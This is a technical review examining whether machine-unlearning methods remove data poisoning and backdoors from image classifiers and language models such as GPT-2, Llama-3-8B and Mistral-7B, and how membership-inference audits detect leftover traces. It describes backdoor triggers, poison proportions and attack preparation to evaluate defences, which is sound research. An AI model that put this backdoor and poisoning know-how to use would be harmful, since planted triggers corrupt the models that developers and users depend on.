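Pawelczyk and colleagues made the attack stronger by removing the limit on pixel changes, because a small number of poisons is hard to make powerful under such a limit. In an experiment by Lu and colleagues on handwritten digits, clipping the poisons to the normal range of pixel values reduced the accuracy loss of a small convolutional network from 9.55 to 5.87 points. Without a limit, however, the altered pictures may contain pixel values that no real picture has, which a simple check of the data could catch. Pawelczyk and colleagues concede that such attacks may not be realistic but argue that they are a good test of unlearning. The attack is also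 slow to prepare, taking about a week for a ResNet-18 compared with half an hour for gradient matching.

### How much accuracy comes back

Some of the unlearning methods largely repaired the damage from this attack, unlike the damage from the targeted attack. The table gives test accuracy before unlearning and after ten epochs of it.

| Model | 750 poisons | 1,000 poisons | 1,250 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
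| Poisoned, no unlearning | 81.67% | 77.20% | 69.62% |
| Continued gradient descent | 87.71% | 87.57% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | 85.48% | 85.45% | 84.15% |
| CFk and EUk | mostly below the poisoned model | mostly below the poisoned model | mostly below the poisoned model |

Continued gradient descent, the simplest method, regained 6 points at the smallest amount of poison and 17 at the largest. Its final accuracy barely depended on how badly the poison had damaged the network. SCRUB regained between 4 and 15 points, ending only 2 to 3 points behind continued gradient descent and well above the poisoned model in every case. Pawelczyk and colleagues' own results are therefore inconsistent with their description of SCRUB as a complete failure against this attack.

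This recovery is unsurprising given how the attack works. The poisons keep the network's parameters poor by opposing the gradient from the clean pictures. Once the owner removes the poisons, nothing opposes that gradient, and it moves the parameters back towards a better model. A gradient-matching attack instead targets a single picture outside the training set, so removing its poisons doesn't leave a comparable gradient to correct the error.

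It is harder to say how complete the recovery is, because the standard of comparison is unclear. Pawelczyk and colleagues never define the "Retrain" column in the published results, and its values rise from 87.04% to 89.24% as the number of unlearning epochs grows. A model fully retrained on the retain set would have a single accuracy regardless of the unlearning budget, so the column must describe something else.

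The column may give the accuracy of a new network after the same small number of epochs on clean data. If so, an owner with a budget of ten epochs would do better to discard the poisoned network and start again than to use any method in the table. But a new network would have to learn remarkably fast to reach 87% at the low end of the range. The column could also record something like the accuracy of a clean model that received extra training, and the paper doesn't make clear which reading is correct.

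The same paper's tests with Gaussian poisons provide a more reliable baseline. In those tests, networks retrained without the poisoned pictures scored 89.9%, 90.1% and 90.6% at the same three doses. Continued gradient descent scored 2.2, 2.5 and 3.9 points below those figures, or about 220 to 390 more mistakes on a test set of 10,000 pictures.

The extra training itself doesn't seem to cause the shortfall. When the researchers continued gradient descent on networks with Gaussian poisons, which do no visible harm, accuracy ended at 90.2%, 90.1% and 89.4% for the three doses. After indiscriminate poisoning, it ended about 2.5 points lower at each dose. Most of that difference is probably damage that the ten epochs did not repair, although the learning rates may have differed between the two experiments. More epochs might close the gap.

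CFk and EUk did worse than doing nothing in most cases, and Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that both methods strengthen the attack. The attacker's chosen parameters can differ from good ones in any layer, including the early ones that both methods freeze, so the last layers would have to work with damaged features.

EUk may have failed simply because the learning rates the researchers searched for this attack were too low for it to relearn three layers in ten epochs. In the Gaussian experiment, where higher rates were available, EUk reached 88.8% at the smallest dose. Low learning rates can't explain CFk's failure in the same way, because CFk starts from the trained layers and doesn't have to relearn them. Its drop below the poisoned model is therefore better evidence that updating only the last layers is the wrong way to repair this kind of damage.

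### Larger networks and later work

All of these results come from ResNet-18, a mid-sized network, and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures. Targeted poisons are a concern for larger classifiers too. Geiping and colleagues poisoned ImageNet in less than four hours on a graphics processor, using a publicly available trained network, and compromised larger models such as ResNet-34 by altering 0.1% of the pictures. But experiments on CIFAR-10 can't show whether a larger network would retain the error as firmly as ResNet-18 does.

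In June 2026, Yoon and colleagues cited the main finding as evidence that existing unlearning methods often fail to remove behaviours learned from poisoned data. They class poisoning as a "derived capability", meaning one that a model acquires from its training examples without memorising them.

Li and colleagues ran a separate test in 2025, again with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and every poisoned example identified. They used cruder attacks that either flipped labels or added a small patch as a backdoor trigger. They found that how well unlearning worked varied significantly with the type and setting of the attack.

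## Do language models keep the poisoned behaviour?

A small language model kept its backdoor after an unlearning method was applied using every poisoned example. Larger models also keep their backdoors when the owner trains them only on clean text. Methods that train against the poisoned examples, or train the model to answer correctly when the trigger is present, weaken backdoors much more. In some tests they work almost as well as retraining.

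### The GPT-2 experiment

Pawelczyk and colleagues fine-tuned the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, on 25,000 film reviews from IMDb. Each training text ended with a sentence stating whether the review was positive or negative. They tested the model by having it complete that sentence for new reviews, choosing the next token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of 50,257.

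The trigger was the word "Disney", which appears in 355 of the training reviews (1.4%). The researchers gave all 355 false labels, then measured the backdoor on the 58 test reviews that contain the word. The attack requires no knowledge of the victim's network and took about seven minutes to prepare.

The paper says in one passage that the researchers flipped the label, so that a positive review became a negative one, but the template printed beside it gives the answer as "Disney". A flipped label is probably harder to learn than a fixed answer, because the model has to classify the review and then give the opposite label, whereas it can give a fixed answer without classifying the review.

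The researchers ran six of their eight methods for one epoch each, leaving out SCRUB and SSD. None removed the backdoor, not even noisy gradient descent and EUk, which had weakened Gaussian poisons in a GPT-2 with an ordinary classifier.

Any backdoor is difficult to remove with methods that use only clean data, because the trigger is missing from that data. Here, none of the 24,645 reviews in the retain set contains it.

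Gradient ascent does train on the poisoned reviews. It somewhat reduced targeted errors in the image classifier but brought no similar improvement in GPT-2, possibly because it had too little training there. The image experiments allowed ten passes over 750 poisoned pictures, while the GPT-2 experiments allowed only one pass over 355 reviews.

The experiment is also fairly coarse. With 58 test reviews, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The researchers cut every text to 128 tokens to save computation, and note that a limit of 256 or 512 would have made the attack substantially stronger. Many film reviews are longer than 128 tokens, so the cut may have removed the word "Disney" from some.

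### A broken model with 100% attack success

EUk, which retrains the last layers from scratch, reduced GPT-2's accuracy to 0%, yet the attack success rate was 100%. Both figures were the same after 0.6, 0.8 and 1 epoch.

Guessing would give about 50% accuracy on a task with two answers, so the model, which scored 0%, was most likely producing tokens other than "positive" or "negative". Pawelczyk and colleagues likewise suspect that EUk severely damaged the model's ability to generate text.

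EUk can repair an image classifier's last layers because the clean pictures contain everything those layers need to learn. But GPT-2's last layers learned from a large body of general text before fine-tuning on reviews. The retain set doesn't include that text, so one epoch of film reviews can't restore what the reset erased.

The 100% figure depends on how the researchers counted a success. When describing the attack, they say it succeeds if the model gives the attacker's answer. When describing the evaluation, they use the misclassification rate on the target reviews, which counts any wrong answer. A model that outputs nonsense scores about 0% on the first definition and 100% on the second.

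EUk's 100% attack success probably came from counting nonsense as successful attacks. A model that answered "Disney" to every review would also have 0% accuracy and 100% attack success, but that is much less likely because EUk trains its new layers only on clean reviews, where "Disney" is never the answer. If the score did count nonsense, EUk ruined the model, and its result leaves open whether the backdoor survived.

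If the score was the misclassification rate, even perfect unlearning would not have brought it to zero. In a related test, GPT-2 models retrained on clean reviews were correct about 88% of the time, so a clean model would probably misclassify about 7 of the 58 reviews.

### Larger models, less information about the poison

Three later papers cover larger models, but none gives the unlearning method every poisoned example. *RapidUn* (Zhao, Lin and Zhao, 2025) gives it a small sample. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) uses no poisoned examples and assumes that the defender knows the trigger. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) uses a detector to find suspicious examples and estimates the trigger from those.

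| Study | Models | Poisoned share | Information given to the method | Compute for unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | GPT-2, 355 million parameters | 1.4% | All 355 poisoned reviews | 1 epoch, after 10 of fine-tuning |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B | About 10% | About 40 of 799 poisoned examples | 0.13 hours, against 10.01 for retraining |
| Bouger and colleagues | Six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters | 1% for each backdoor | The trigger | 20 steps, after 50 to insert the backdoors |
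| Chapagain and colleagues | Two BERT models, three models of about 7 billion parameters | 10% of examples outside the attacker's class | Examples flagged by a detector | 10 epochs, after 5 of fine-tuning |

So only the GPT-2 experiment meets the condition that every poisoned example is known. The models tested are also small by current standards. Some models with public weights passed a trillion parameters in 2025, more than 100 times the size of the largest model in the table and nearly 3,000 times the size of GPT-2.

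### Clean text alone

Experiments on larger models do support one part of the GPT-2 result, that continued training on clean text leaves a backdoor in place. When Zhao and colleagues trained a poisoned Llama-3-8B on about 120 clean examples, the attack success rate rose from 84.4% to 86.0%. On Mistral-7B it rose from 62.5% to 66.5%.

Backdoors can survive training on far more than a hundred or so examples, so a lack of data may not explain why they persist. As a control, Bouger and colleagues trained backdoored models on ordinary web text for 20 steps of about four million tokens each. This had no effect on the backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B, although it took 40% as many steps as inserting them had, compared with a budget of only 10% in the main study.

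### Training against a sample of the poison

Zhao and colleagues poisoned a set of instructions and answers by adding trigger phrases to the instructions and replacing the answers with fluent science-fiction nonsense, such as the claim that people can acquire Bitcoin only by telepathy. They tested the models on the trigger phrases used in training and on new variants of them.

All the approximate methods in the comparison train only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a frozen network. The poisoned parameters stay unchanged, and the adapter has to counteract them. The table shows how often the models still gave a contaminated answer.

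| Method | Llama-3-8B, known triggers | Llama-3-8B, new variants | Mistral-7B, known triggers | Mistral-7B, new variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no unlearning | 84.4% | 46.2% | 62.5% | 26.0% |
| Fisher forgetting | 83.0% | 43.7% | 66.9% | 27.7% |
| Gradient ascent with clean data | 25.3% | 13.2% | 38.4% | 18.6% |
| LoReUn | 21.4% | 12.5% | 41.4% | 18.8% |
| RapidUn | 15.3% | 9.6% | 22.4% | 11.8% |
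| Retrained | 5.0% | 4.5% | 3.0% | 3.8% |

Fisher forgetting, which penalises changes to important parameters, barely weakened the backdoor. The other three methods, which like NegGrad+ raise the loss on poisoned examples while lowering it on clean ones, weakened it considerably using a twentieth of the poisoned examples. However, the attack still worked at least twice as often after every method as it did after retraining.

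LoReUn and RapidUn differ from plain gradient ascent in giving some examples more weight than others. LoReUn sets the weights by each example's loss. RapidUn minimises

$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} v_i\,\ell_i(\theta) \;-\; \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j \in F} v_j\,\ell_j(\theta)$$

where $R$ and $F$ are the small clean and poisoned samples, $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and $v_i$ is its weight. To choose the weights, it first estimates how much training on each example affects the model's loss on every other example. Broadly, a poisoned example gets a high weight if it strongly affects other poisoned examples and barely affects clean ones. The method limits the weights so that none is more than 15 times another.

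Most of the benefit of unequal weights comes from accounting for how examples within the same sample affect each other. With equal weights, the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B was 25.3%. Accounting for these effects within the poisoned sample and within the clean sample reduced it to 16.3%. Also accounting for effects between the two samples reduced it to 15.3%, but this further drop is no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

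The choice of clean examples also affects how well unlearning works. When Zhao and colleagues picked clean examples that closely resembled the poisoned ones, the attack success rate after equal-weight gradient ascent rose from 23.7% to 33.8%. With such examples, the two halves of the objective push the model in opposite directions on similar text. RapidUn's rate rose only from 14.8% to 17.4%.

The results were much worse on Alpaca, a larger dataset of about 57,000 instructions. Retraining lowered the attack success rate by 96.7 percentage points, so the poisoned model's rate must have been at least that high. RapidUn lowered it by 29 points, which leaves at least 67%, and plain gradient ascent lowered it by 9. Zhao and colleagues call RapidUn's suppression competitive, but it left most of the poisoned behaviour in place. Its advantage here is speed, since it took about eight minutes and retraining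 took ten hours.

Giving the methods more poisoned examples might have helped. RapidUn left the first Llama-3-8B model with an attack success rate of 24% when given 10 examples and about 15% when given 40. The experiments used at most 80, a tenth of the poison, so they don't show how any of these methods would perform with the complete list.

The repaired models also predicted ordinary text less well than retrained ones. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and can be read as the number of equally likely options for the next token. After RapidUn it was 44.6 on Llama-3-8B and 46.9 on Mistral-7B, compared with 30.6 and 19.7 after retraining. Retraining used the whole clean dataset, while RapidUn used about 120 examples. Zhao and colleagues accept that their tests don't establish that RapidUn is equivalent to retraining or that it removes hazardous knowledge.

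### Training on the trigger with a correct answer

An owner who knows the trigger can also insert it into clean text and train the model to continue as if it weren't there. Unlike training on ordinary clean text, this directly trains the model to respond differently to the trigger. It is not strictly unlearning, because the owner adds new training data and doesn't use the poisoned examples.

Bouger and colleagues applied this to models with up to eight backdoors, each with its own trigger of three unusual words. One trigger switched the output to French and another to German. Others made the tone positive or negative, forced upper or lower case, or made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The researchers inserted most of the backdoors by further training existing models. In the Gaperon models, the developers had already inserted the language-switching backdoors during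 the original training.

Twenty steps of training on fresh web text were enough to suppress a backdoor's trigger when that trigger was added to 1% of the samples and the original continuations were left unchanged. Removing one backdoor often weakened others. In Llama 3.1 8B, training the model to ignore the German trigger or either of the letter-case triggers also suppressed the French one.

This suggests that a developer could defend against unknown triggers by planting backdoors and then removing them, in the hope of removing an attacker's backdoor at the same time. Bouger and colleagues found that removal carries over from one backdoor to another when both require similar changes to the network's internal activity. But the two backdoors that produce a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the other kinds, with success rates still near 100% on average in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the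 "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't tell whether this defence has removed it.

Chapagain and colleagues developed a similar method for text classifiers, called TICU. It takes a clean text, makes a copy with the trigger inserted, and trains the model to treat the two alike. The objective is

$$L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{pred}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{rep}} + 0.05\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

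The first term is the ordinary loss on clean text. $L_{\text{pred}}$ measures how much the trigger changes the model's output probabilities, and $L_{\text{rep}}$ measures how much it changes the model's internal representation of the text. The last term keeps the parameters $\theta$ near their poisoned values $\theta_0$, to protect accuracy.

They tested it on all 45 combinations of five models, three datasets and three kinds of trigger. The table gives their results for Llama-2 7B on short film reviews, where the attacker wants the model to classify every review as positive. In each cell, the first figure is the share of negative reviews that the trigger flips to positive, and the second is accuracy on all reviews containing the trigger.

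| Trigger | Poisoned | Best earlier method | TICU | Retrained (accuracy only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 91.3% / 54.2% | 7.2% / 95.0% (NPO) | 9.9% / 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Fixed phrase | 99.1% / 50.4% | 7.8% / 91.2% (RGA) | 9.0% / 92.0% | 93.9% |
| Sentence structure | 93.1% / 53.2% | 6.0% / 66.9% (NPO) | 20.0% / 79.4% | 79.0% |

RGA is a version of gradient ascent that limits how far the optimisation can run. NPO came within about one point of the retrained model on the rare-word backdoor. Existing methods can therefore almost completely remove some simple backdoors from a model of this size, even when a detector supplies the examples.

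In 30 of the 45 combinations, TICU's accuracy on triggered text was closer to the retrained model's than the best earlier method's was. In the two BERT models, which have at most 110 million parameters, the best earlier method came within two points of retraining in 16 of 18 combinations. In the 7-billion-parameter models, it did so in only 8 of 27, and TICU did so in 14. Model size seems to matter for both methods, but the difference may come from how the models were trained, because the researchers trained all of the parameters in the small models and only about 0.3% in the large ones.

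The worst case was Mistral 7B on news articles with the sentence-structure trigger. After TICU, the model had a flip rate of 69% and an accuracy of 47%, compared with 79% accuracy for the retrained model. The best earlier method did no better than TICU.

These results are limited evidence about known poison because Chapagain and colleagues didn't measure how many poisoned examples their detector found or run the methods with the true list. A failure could come from either the detector or the unlearning. TICU ran for ten epochs on models that had needed only five epochs of fine-tuning, and each step processed two copies of the text, so an owner who could identify the poison would have used less compute by repeating the fine-tuning on clean data.

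### Forgetting the wrong answer and recovering the right one

The sentence-structure trigger in the table is another case where a low attack success rate is misleading. After NPO, Llama-2 classified only 6% of the negative triggered reviews as positive, compared with 20% after TICU. But its accuracy on all triggered reviews was 12 points below the retrained model's. About half of the test reviews are negative, so these figures imply that it classified only about 40% of the positive ones correctly. NPO had changed the model from classifying nearly every triggered review as positive to classifying most of them as negative. These figures are averages of three runs that varied widely, but the trigger was clearly still affecting the answers.

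Chapagain and colleagues call this trigger shifting, and it follows from how gradient ascent works. A classifier gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities. On a poisoned example, gradient ascent lowers the score of the attacker's class and raises the score of every other class in proportion to its current probability. If a model assigns 97% to the attacker's class and 2%, 0.5% and 0.5% to the rest, ascent raises the score of the 2% class four times as fast as the scores of the other two, whether or not that class is correct.

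When there are only two classes, a model that stops giving the wrong answer must give the right one. A language model that writes free text has tens of thousands of possible next tokens, and almost all of them are wrong. Zhao and colleagues measured attack success by looking for words typical of the poisoned answers, then used a second language model to check for off-topic or contaminated text. Both tests can show that the model has stopped writing science fiction, but neither measures whether its new answer is correct.

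Making a false answer less likely does not necessarily restore the correct one. Suppose poisoned text has taught a model that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Gradient ascent can make "Sydney" less likely, but the model might then answer "Melbourne" or produce nonsense. A model that had never seen the false text would answer "Canberra", provided the rest of its training data taught it so. RESTOR (Rezaei et al., 2025) tests whether a model trained on false facts regains its original knowledge after unlearning.

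Whether unlearning can restore the correct fact depends partly on the clean data. If the retain set contains the fact, further training can teach it to the model again. If the model learned the fact from earlier training text that its owner no longer has, unlearning can recover only what the poisoned parameters still store.

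## Can a model pass the usual tests and still carry traces of the poison?

A model can pass the most common test of unlearning while its parameters still depend on the poisoned examples. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed this by recording the noise in their Gaussian poisons and finding faint statistical traces of it in the model after unlearning.

### Loss on the forget set

The simplest check is the model's loss on the forget set. After successful unlearning, this loss should match the retrained model's, which depends on the examples and isn't necessarily higher than the low value that training produced. Pawelczyk and colleagues give three cases. If the forget set is an entire class, the retrained model should fail on it. If it is a random sample of clean pictures, the retrained model should classify most of them correctly. If it contains pictures that the original model already got wrong,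 nobody can predict the result.

A model retrained without the poison has a high loss on a picture with a trigger and a false label, because it never learned to link the two. Its loss on a clean-label poison is usually low, so an unlearning method that raises the loss on such examples makes the model less like the retrained one. A high loss can also come from general damage to the model, which may still retain information about the poison.

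### The loss-threshold test

Most researchers therefore use membership inference, which guesses from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. The standard version classifies an example $z$ as a training example if

$$\ell(\theta; z) \le \tau$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\tau$ is a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of forget-set examples that the test classifies as training examples. The false positive rate is the share of examples the model never saw that it classifies the same way. After perfect unlearning the two rates are equal at every threshold, because the model treats both groups alike.

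Researchers often compare methods by the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. This strict threshold is more likely than an average over all thresholds to reveal a small group of examples that an attacker could identify with near certainty.

Losses also differ between pictures for reasons unrelated to training. A sharp, typical photograph of a truck may have a lower loss in a model that wasn't trained on it than an odd photograph has in a model trained on it. Keeping false positives at 1% requires a threshold so low that only the easiest unseen pictures fall below it, and easy training pictures are hard to tell apart from those.

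In the main study's image experiment, the standard test did no better than chance at low false positive rates even before unlearning. Most of the eight unlearning methods then appeared to succeed, but a method that did nothing would have too. Passing the test therefore didn't show that the poison's traces were gone, because the test couldn't detect them to begin with.

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, also object that many membership tests learn to separate training examples from unseen ones, but an unlearned example may resemble neither. The model may therefore not have forgotten an example even if the test doesn't classify it as a training example. They describe the resulting error as unavoidable, but they prove only an upper limit on it, which rises as unlearned examples differ more from those the test learned from. This weakens the guarantee for such tests but doesn't show that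 they must make errors.

### A separate test for each example

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy*, addressed both problems with a test called U-LiRA. It works as follows for a single picture:

1. Train many models that include the picture, then unlearn it from each.
2. Train many other models without the picture.
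3. Record the probability $p$ that each model gives to the picture's label, and convert it to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
4. Fit one normal distribution to the values from the first group of models and another to the values from the second.
5. Compute the same value for the model under test and see which distribution makes it more likely.

The picture's difficulty no longer matters, because the tester compares the picture only with itself. The comparison also uses models that have unlearned the picture, so it tests the unlearning directly. Perfect unlearning would make the two distributions identical.

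Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. From each network, they separately unlearned 40 different sets of 200 pictures, all from one class, which gave 10,240 unlearned models. They then compared how well two attacks could identify training pictures. One was U-LiRA, and the other was an attack that needs less compute and applies a single rule to every picture. Before unlearning, both attacks were over 78% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. After unlearning with the two best methods, SCRUB and ℓ1-sparsity, the single-rule attack's accuracy fell below 55%, while U-LiRA's margin over guessing was two to three times as large as the single-rule attack's.

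These networks reached only 73% accuracy on test images, because the researchers trained each one on half the usual data without data augmentation. The networks probably memorised more than well-trained ones would, which makes it easier to infer which examples were in their training data. The attack that needs less compute ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so a weak test may still be useful for comparing them even when it overstates how well they all work.

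The average also hid differences between pictures. Every method made some forget-set pictures easier to identify than they had been before unlearning. One reason is that a method can raise a picture's loss too much. A loss far higher than in any model trained without the picture makes it as easy to identify as a loss that is too low. Pictures reach the right loss at different times, so a method that stops at a single point for the whole forget set stops too early for some and too late for others.

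Hayes and colleagues also tested PaLM 2 S, one of Google's language models. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers plus 300 of their own, in three sets of 100. One set contained random characters and another contained invented private details. The third, which they called poison, paired harmless questions with false or hostile answers, such as the claim that the moon is made of cheddar cheese and cardboard. The model memorised all 300. The researchers then unlearned one complete set at a time, so every example to be removed was known. U-LiRA's accuracy stayed above 80% for the poison and the private details.

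Part of that 80% may come from the experiment's design. The comparison models had trained on none of the 300 added examples, while the unlearned models had trained on all of them and then unlearned only the 100 poisoned ones. A model that had perfectly forgotten the poison would still have learned from the other 200, some of them in the same short question-and-answer style, and that could change its loss on the poison. A fairer comparison would use models trained on everything except the poison.

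Stopping the unlearning separately for each example did not solve the problem. Hayes and colleagues tried this on the random strings, dropping each string from the unlearning batches once its probability fell to the level expected from a model that had never seen it. The probabilities of many dropped strings kept falling, probably because unlearning the remaining strings made the model assign a low probability to any random string. U-LiRA was still over 75% accurate when they stopped unlearning.

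### Planting noise and looking for it

U-LiRA needs a large number of extra models. Pawelczyk and colleagues designed a test that needs only one training run, because the tester plants the evidence in advance. The tester chooses some training pictures and adds random noise to each:

$$x' = x + \xi, \qquad \xi \sim N(0, s^2 I_d)$$

Here $x$ is the clean picture, $\xi$ is the noise, $s^2$ is its variance and $d$ is the number of pixel values. The label stays the same. The tester records every $\xi$, trains the model on the noisy pictures along with the rest of the data, and then unlearns the noisy pictures.

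To look for the noise, the tester goes back to the clean picture and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture rather than the parameters:

$$g = \nabla_x\, \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

This gives the direction in which a change to the pixels would raise the loss fastest. The test statistic is the normalised inner product of this gradient with the recorded noise:

$$I = \frac{g \cdot \xi}{s\,\|g\|}$$

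Suppose the model is independent of the noise $\xi$, which is true if it never trained on the noisy picture. Then we can treat $g$ as fixed, and $g \cdot \xi$ is a sum of independent normal variables $g_i \xi_i$ with variances $g_i^2 s^2$. The sum has mean 0 and variance $s^2\|g\|^2$. Dividing it by $s\|g\|$ gives a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and variance 1, for any network and picture.

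If the model did train on the noisy picture, its gradient may depend on the noise, and the mean of $I$ over all the noisy pictures then moves away from 0. The reason is that training lowers the loss at $x + \xi$, which to a first approximation is

$$\ell(x + \xi) \approx \ell(x) + g \cdot \xi$$

A model that fits the noisy picture better than the clean one therefore tends to have a negative $g \cdot \xi$. Pawelczyk and colleagues' histograms do show negative means, but their text describes a positive shift and classifies a picture as a training example when $I$ is above a threshold. With negative means, the rule would have to be that $I$ is below a threshold. The strength of the trace depends only on the size of the shift, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the results as long as the code used the right direction.

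For CIFAR-10 the researchers used a noise variance of 0.32, or a standard deviation of about 0.57. They describe the noise as visually undetectable, which is doubtful. Even if they first rescaled the pixel values to a standard deviation of 1, as is common, the noise would be more than half as large as the normal variation in those values. Visible noise matters little if the aim is to test unlearning rather than to deceive someone inspecting the data.

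### How large the trace is

In one example, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 on data that included 750 noisy pictures, then used noisy gradient descent to unlearn them. With fresh noise not used in training, the mean of $I$ was 0.013, close to the expected 0. With the recorded noise, the mean shifted by 0.346 before unlearning and 0.234 afterwards. The spread stayed close to 1 in every case.

For two normal distributions with the same spread and means that differ by $\mu$, the best possible test has a true positive rate of

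$$\text{TPR} = 1 - \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1 - \text{FPR}) - \mu\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and FPR is the false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.326. Before unlearning, the true positive rate is $1 - \Phi(2.326 - 0.346) = 1 - \Phi(1.980)$, or about 2.4%. After unlearning it is $1 - \Phi(2.092)$, or about 1.8%. Perfect unlearning would give 1%.

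A tester who accepts a 1% false positive rate would identify about 18 of the 750 noisy pictures before unlearning and 14 afterwards. Chance alone would give 7 or 8. The evidence for any single picture is poor. Even with the best threshold, a tester would tell recorded noise from fresh noise correctly 57% of the time before unlearning and 55% afterwards.

The evidence from all 750 pictures together is much stronger. The average of 750 independent standard normal values has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{750}$, or about 0.037. The remaining shift of 0.234 is more than six times that, so chance is an implausible explanation. The model still depends on the noisy pictures as a group, although the tester can rarely tell which ones it trained on.

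High-dimensional inputs make such a weak dependence measurable. In the extreme case where the model has memorised only the noise, so that $g = \xi$, the statistic is $\|\xi\|/s$, or about $\sqrt{d}$. Pawelczyk and colleagues print $\sqrt{d/2}$ instead, because here they divide by $\sqrt{2d}$ rather than by the length of the gradient. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so their definition gives a shift of about 55, while the printed formula gives about 39. The error doesn't affect the experiments, which measure the shift directly.

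The measured shift of 0.346, out of a maximum of 55, corresponds to an average cosine of only about 0.006 between the gradient and the noise. The shift grew with the number of values in each picture as the size increased from 26 × 26 to 32 × 32 pixels, though with diminishing returns.

### Results by method

The table shows the published results for ResNet-18. Each cell lists test accuracy, then the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. The retrained model's true positive rate of 1.0% is the theoretical value.

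| Method | 750 noisy pictures | 1,000 noisy pictures | 1,250 noisy pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning (trace only) | 2.8% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| Continued gradient descent | 90.2% / 2.8% | 90.1% / 2.8% | 89.4% / 2.9% |
| CFk | 90.2% / 2.7% | 90.1% / 2.7% | 89.4% / 3.0% |
| EUk | 88.8% / 2.6% | 88.7% / 2.2% | 87.9% / 2.4% |
| NegGrad+ | 85.0% / 2.4% | 86.0% / 2.0% | 86.1% / 2.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 62.1% / 1.8% | 68.2% / 1.6% | 71.9% / 1.6% |
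| Noisy gradient descent | 87.3% / 1.5% | 87.2% / 1.6% | 86.5% / 1.6% |
| Retrained | 89.9% / 1.0% | 90.1% / 1.0% | 90.6% / 1.0% |

Continued gradient descent and CFk barely changed the trace. The two methods have exactly the same accuracies at all three doses, which may be a copying error. EUk and NegGrad+ weakened the trace slightly. Gradient ascent weakened it more but ruined the network.

Noisy gradient descent came closest to succeeding. It removed more than 60% of the excess over chance at every dose, but lowered accuracy by 2.6 to 4.1 points. At the smallest dose, the rate fell from 2.8% to 1.5%, which the formula converts to a fall in the shift from about 0.42 to 0.16. This is a much larger reduction than in the worked example, which used the lower of the two noise levels that the researchers tried, so the table may come from the higher one.

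With noisy gradient descent, the true positive rate fell from 2.0% after 6 epochs to 1.7% after 8 and 1.5% after 10, while accuracy fell from 88.6% to 87.8%. More epochs might therefore bring the rate close to chance, if the owner could accept the loss of accuracy. EUk's rate stayed at about 2.6% throughout.

The researchers could not add noise to words, so for GPT-2 they added it to the embeddings, the lists of numbers the model uses to represent tokens. They also replaced the text output with a two-class classifier. The table uses a looser false positive rate of 10%.

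| Method | About 375 noisy reviews | About 625 noisy reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning (trace only) | 11.9% | 14.3% |
| Continued gradient descent | 88.5% / 11.9% | 88.8% / 14.4% |
| NegGrad+ | 88.4% / 11.7% | 88.9% / 14.6% |
| SCRUB | 88.2% / 11.7% | 81.8% / 13.0% |
| Noisy gradient descent | 88.3% / 12.1% | 81.4% / 11.0% |
| Retrained | 87.9% / 10.0% | 88.5% / 10.0% |

At the smaller dose, the trace is barely above chance even before unlearning. A rate of 11.9% means the test identified about 45 of 375 reviews, compared with 37 or 38 by chance. The researchers averaged five runs, so the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points if the runs were independent. None of the differences between methods in that column is larger than this, so the column provides almost no evidence about unlearning.

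The larger dose left a clearer trace. Noisy gradient descent removed most of it but left accuracy about 7 points below the retrained model's. SCRUB lost nearly as much accuracy and removed less than a third of the excess over chance. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB does well at this task, but these figures hardly support that claim.

### Audits since the main study

In *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025) used the Gaussian test on their own ResNet-18 networks and got a more hopeful result. They trained the networks for 150 epochs, then continued training on the retain set for up to 25 more. They counted how many of these extra epochs it took for accuracy on the forget set, a membership test and the Gaussian score to each come within 5% of the retrained model. Forget sets whose pictures had produced large gradients during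 the original training took longer.

They also compared networks by their loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along a straight line between two sets of parameters. The barrier between the unlearned and retrained networks was about as low as the barrier between two retrained networks.

Several differences could explain why plain continued training worked better here than in the main study. The researchers set the budget at a sixth of the original training rather than a tenth, searched systematically for a good learning rate, and used a noise variance of 0.062, about a fifth of the main study's. A margin of 5% is hard to interpret for the Gaussian score because its ideal value is zero, and a network can come within a margin while keeping some of the trace. Still, the result suggests that the main study's failures depend partly on its settings.

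Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, reached a harsher conclusion with a test that pools evidence from the whole forget set. They set aside 4,500 pictures from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. In each run, they trained a network on the retain set and a random half of these pictures, then unlearned that half. The auditor had to guess which of the 4,500 pictures the network had trained on, but could skip the 1,500 least certain ones.

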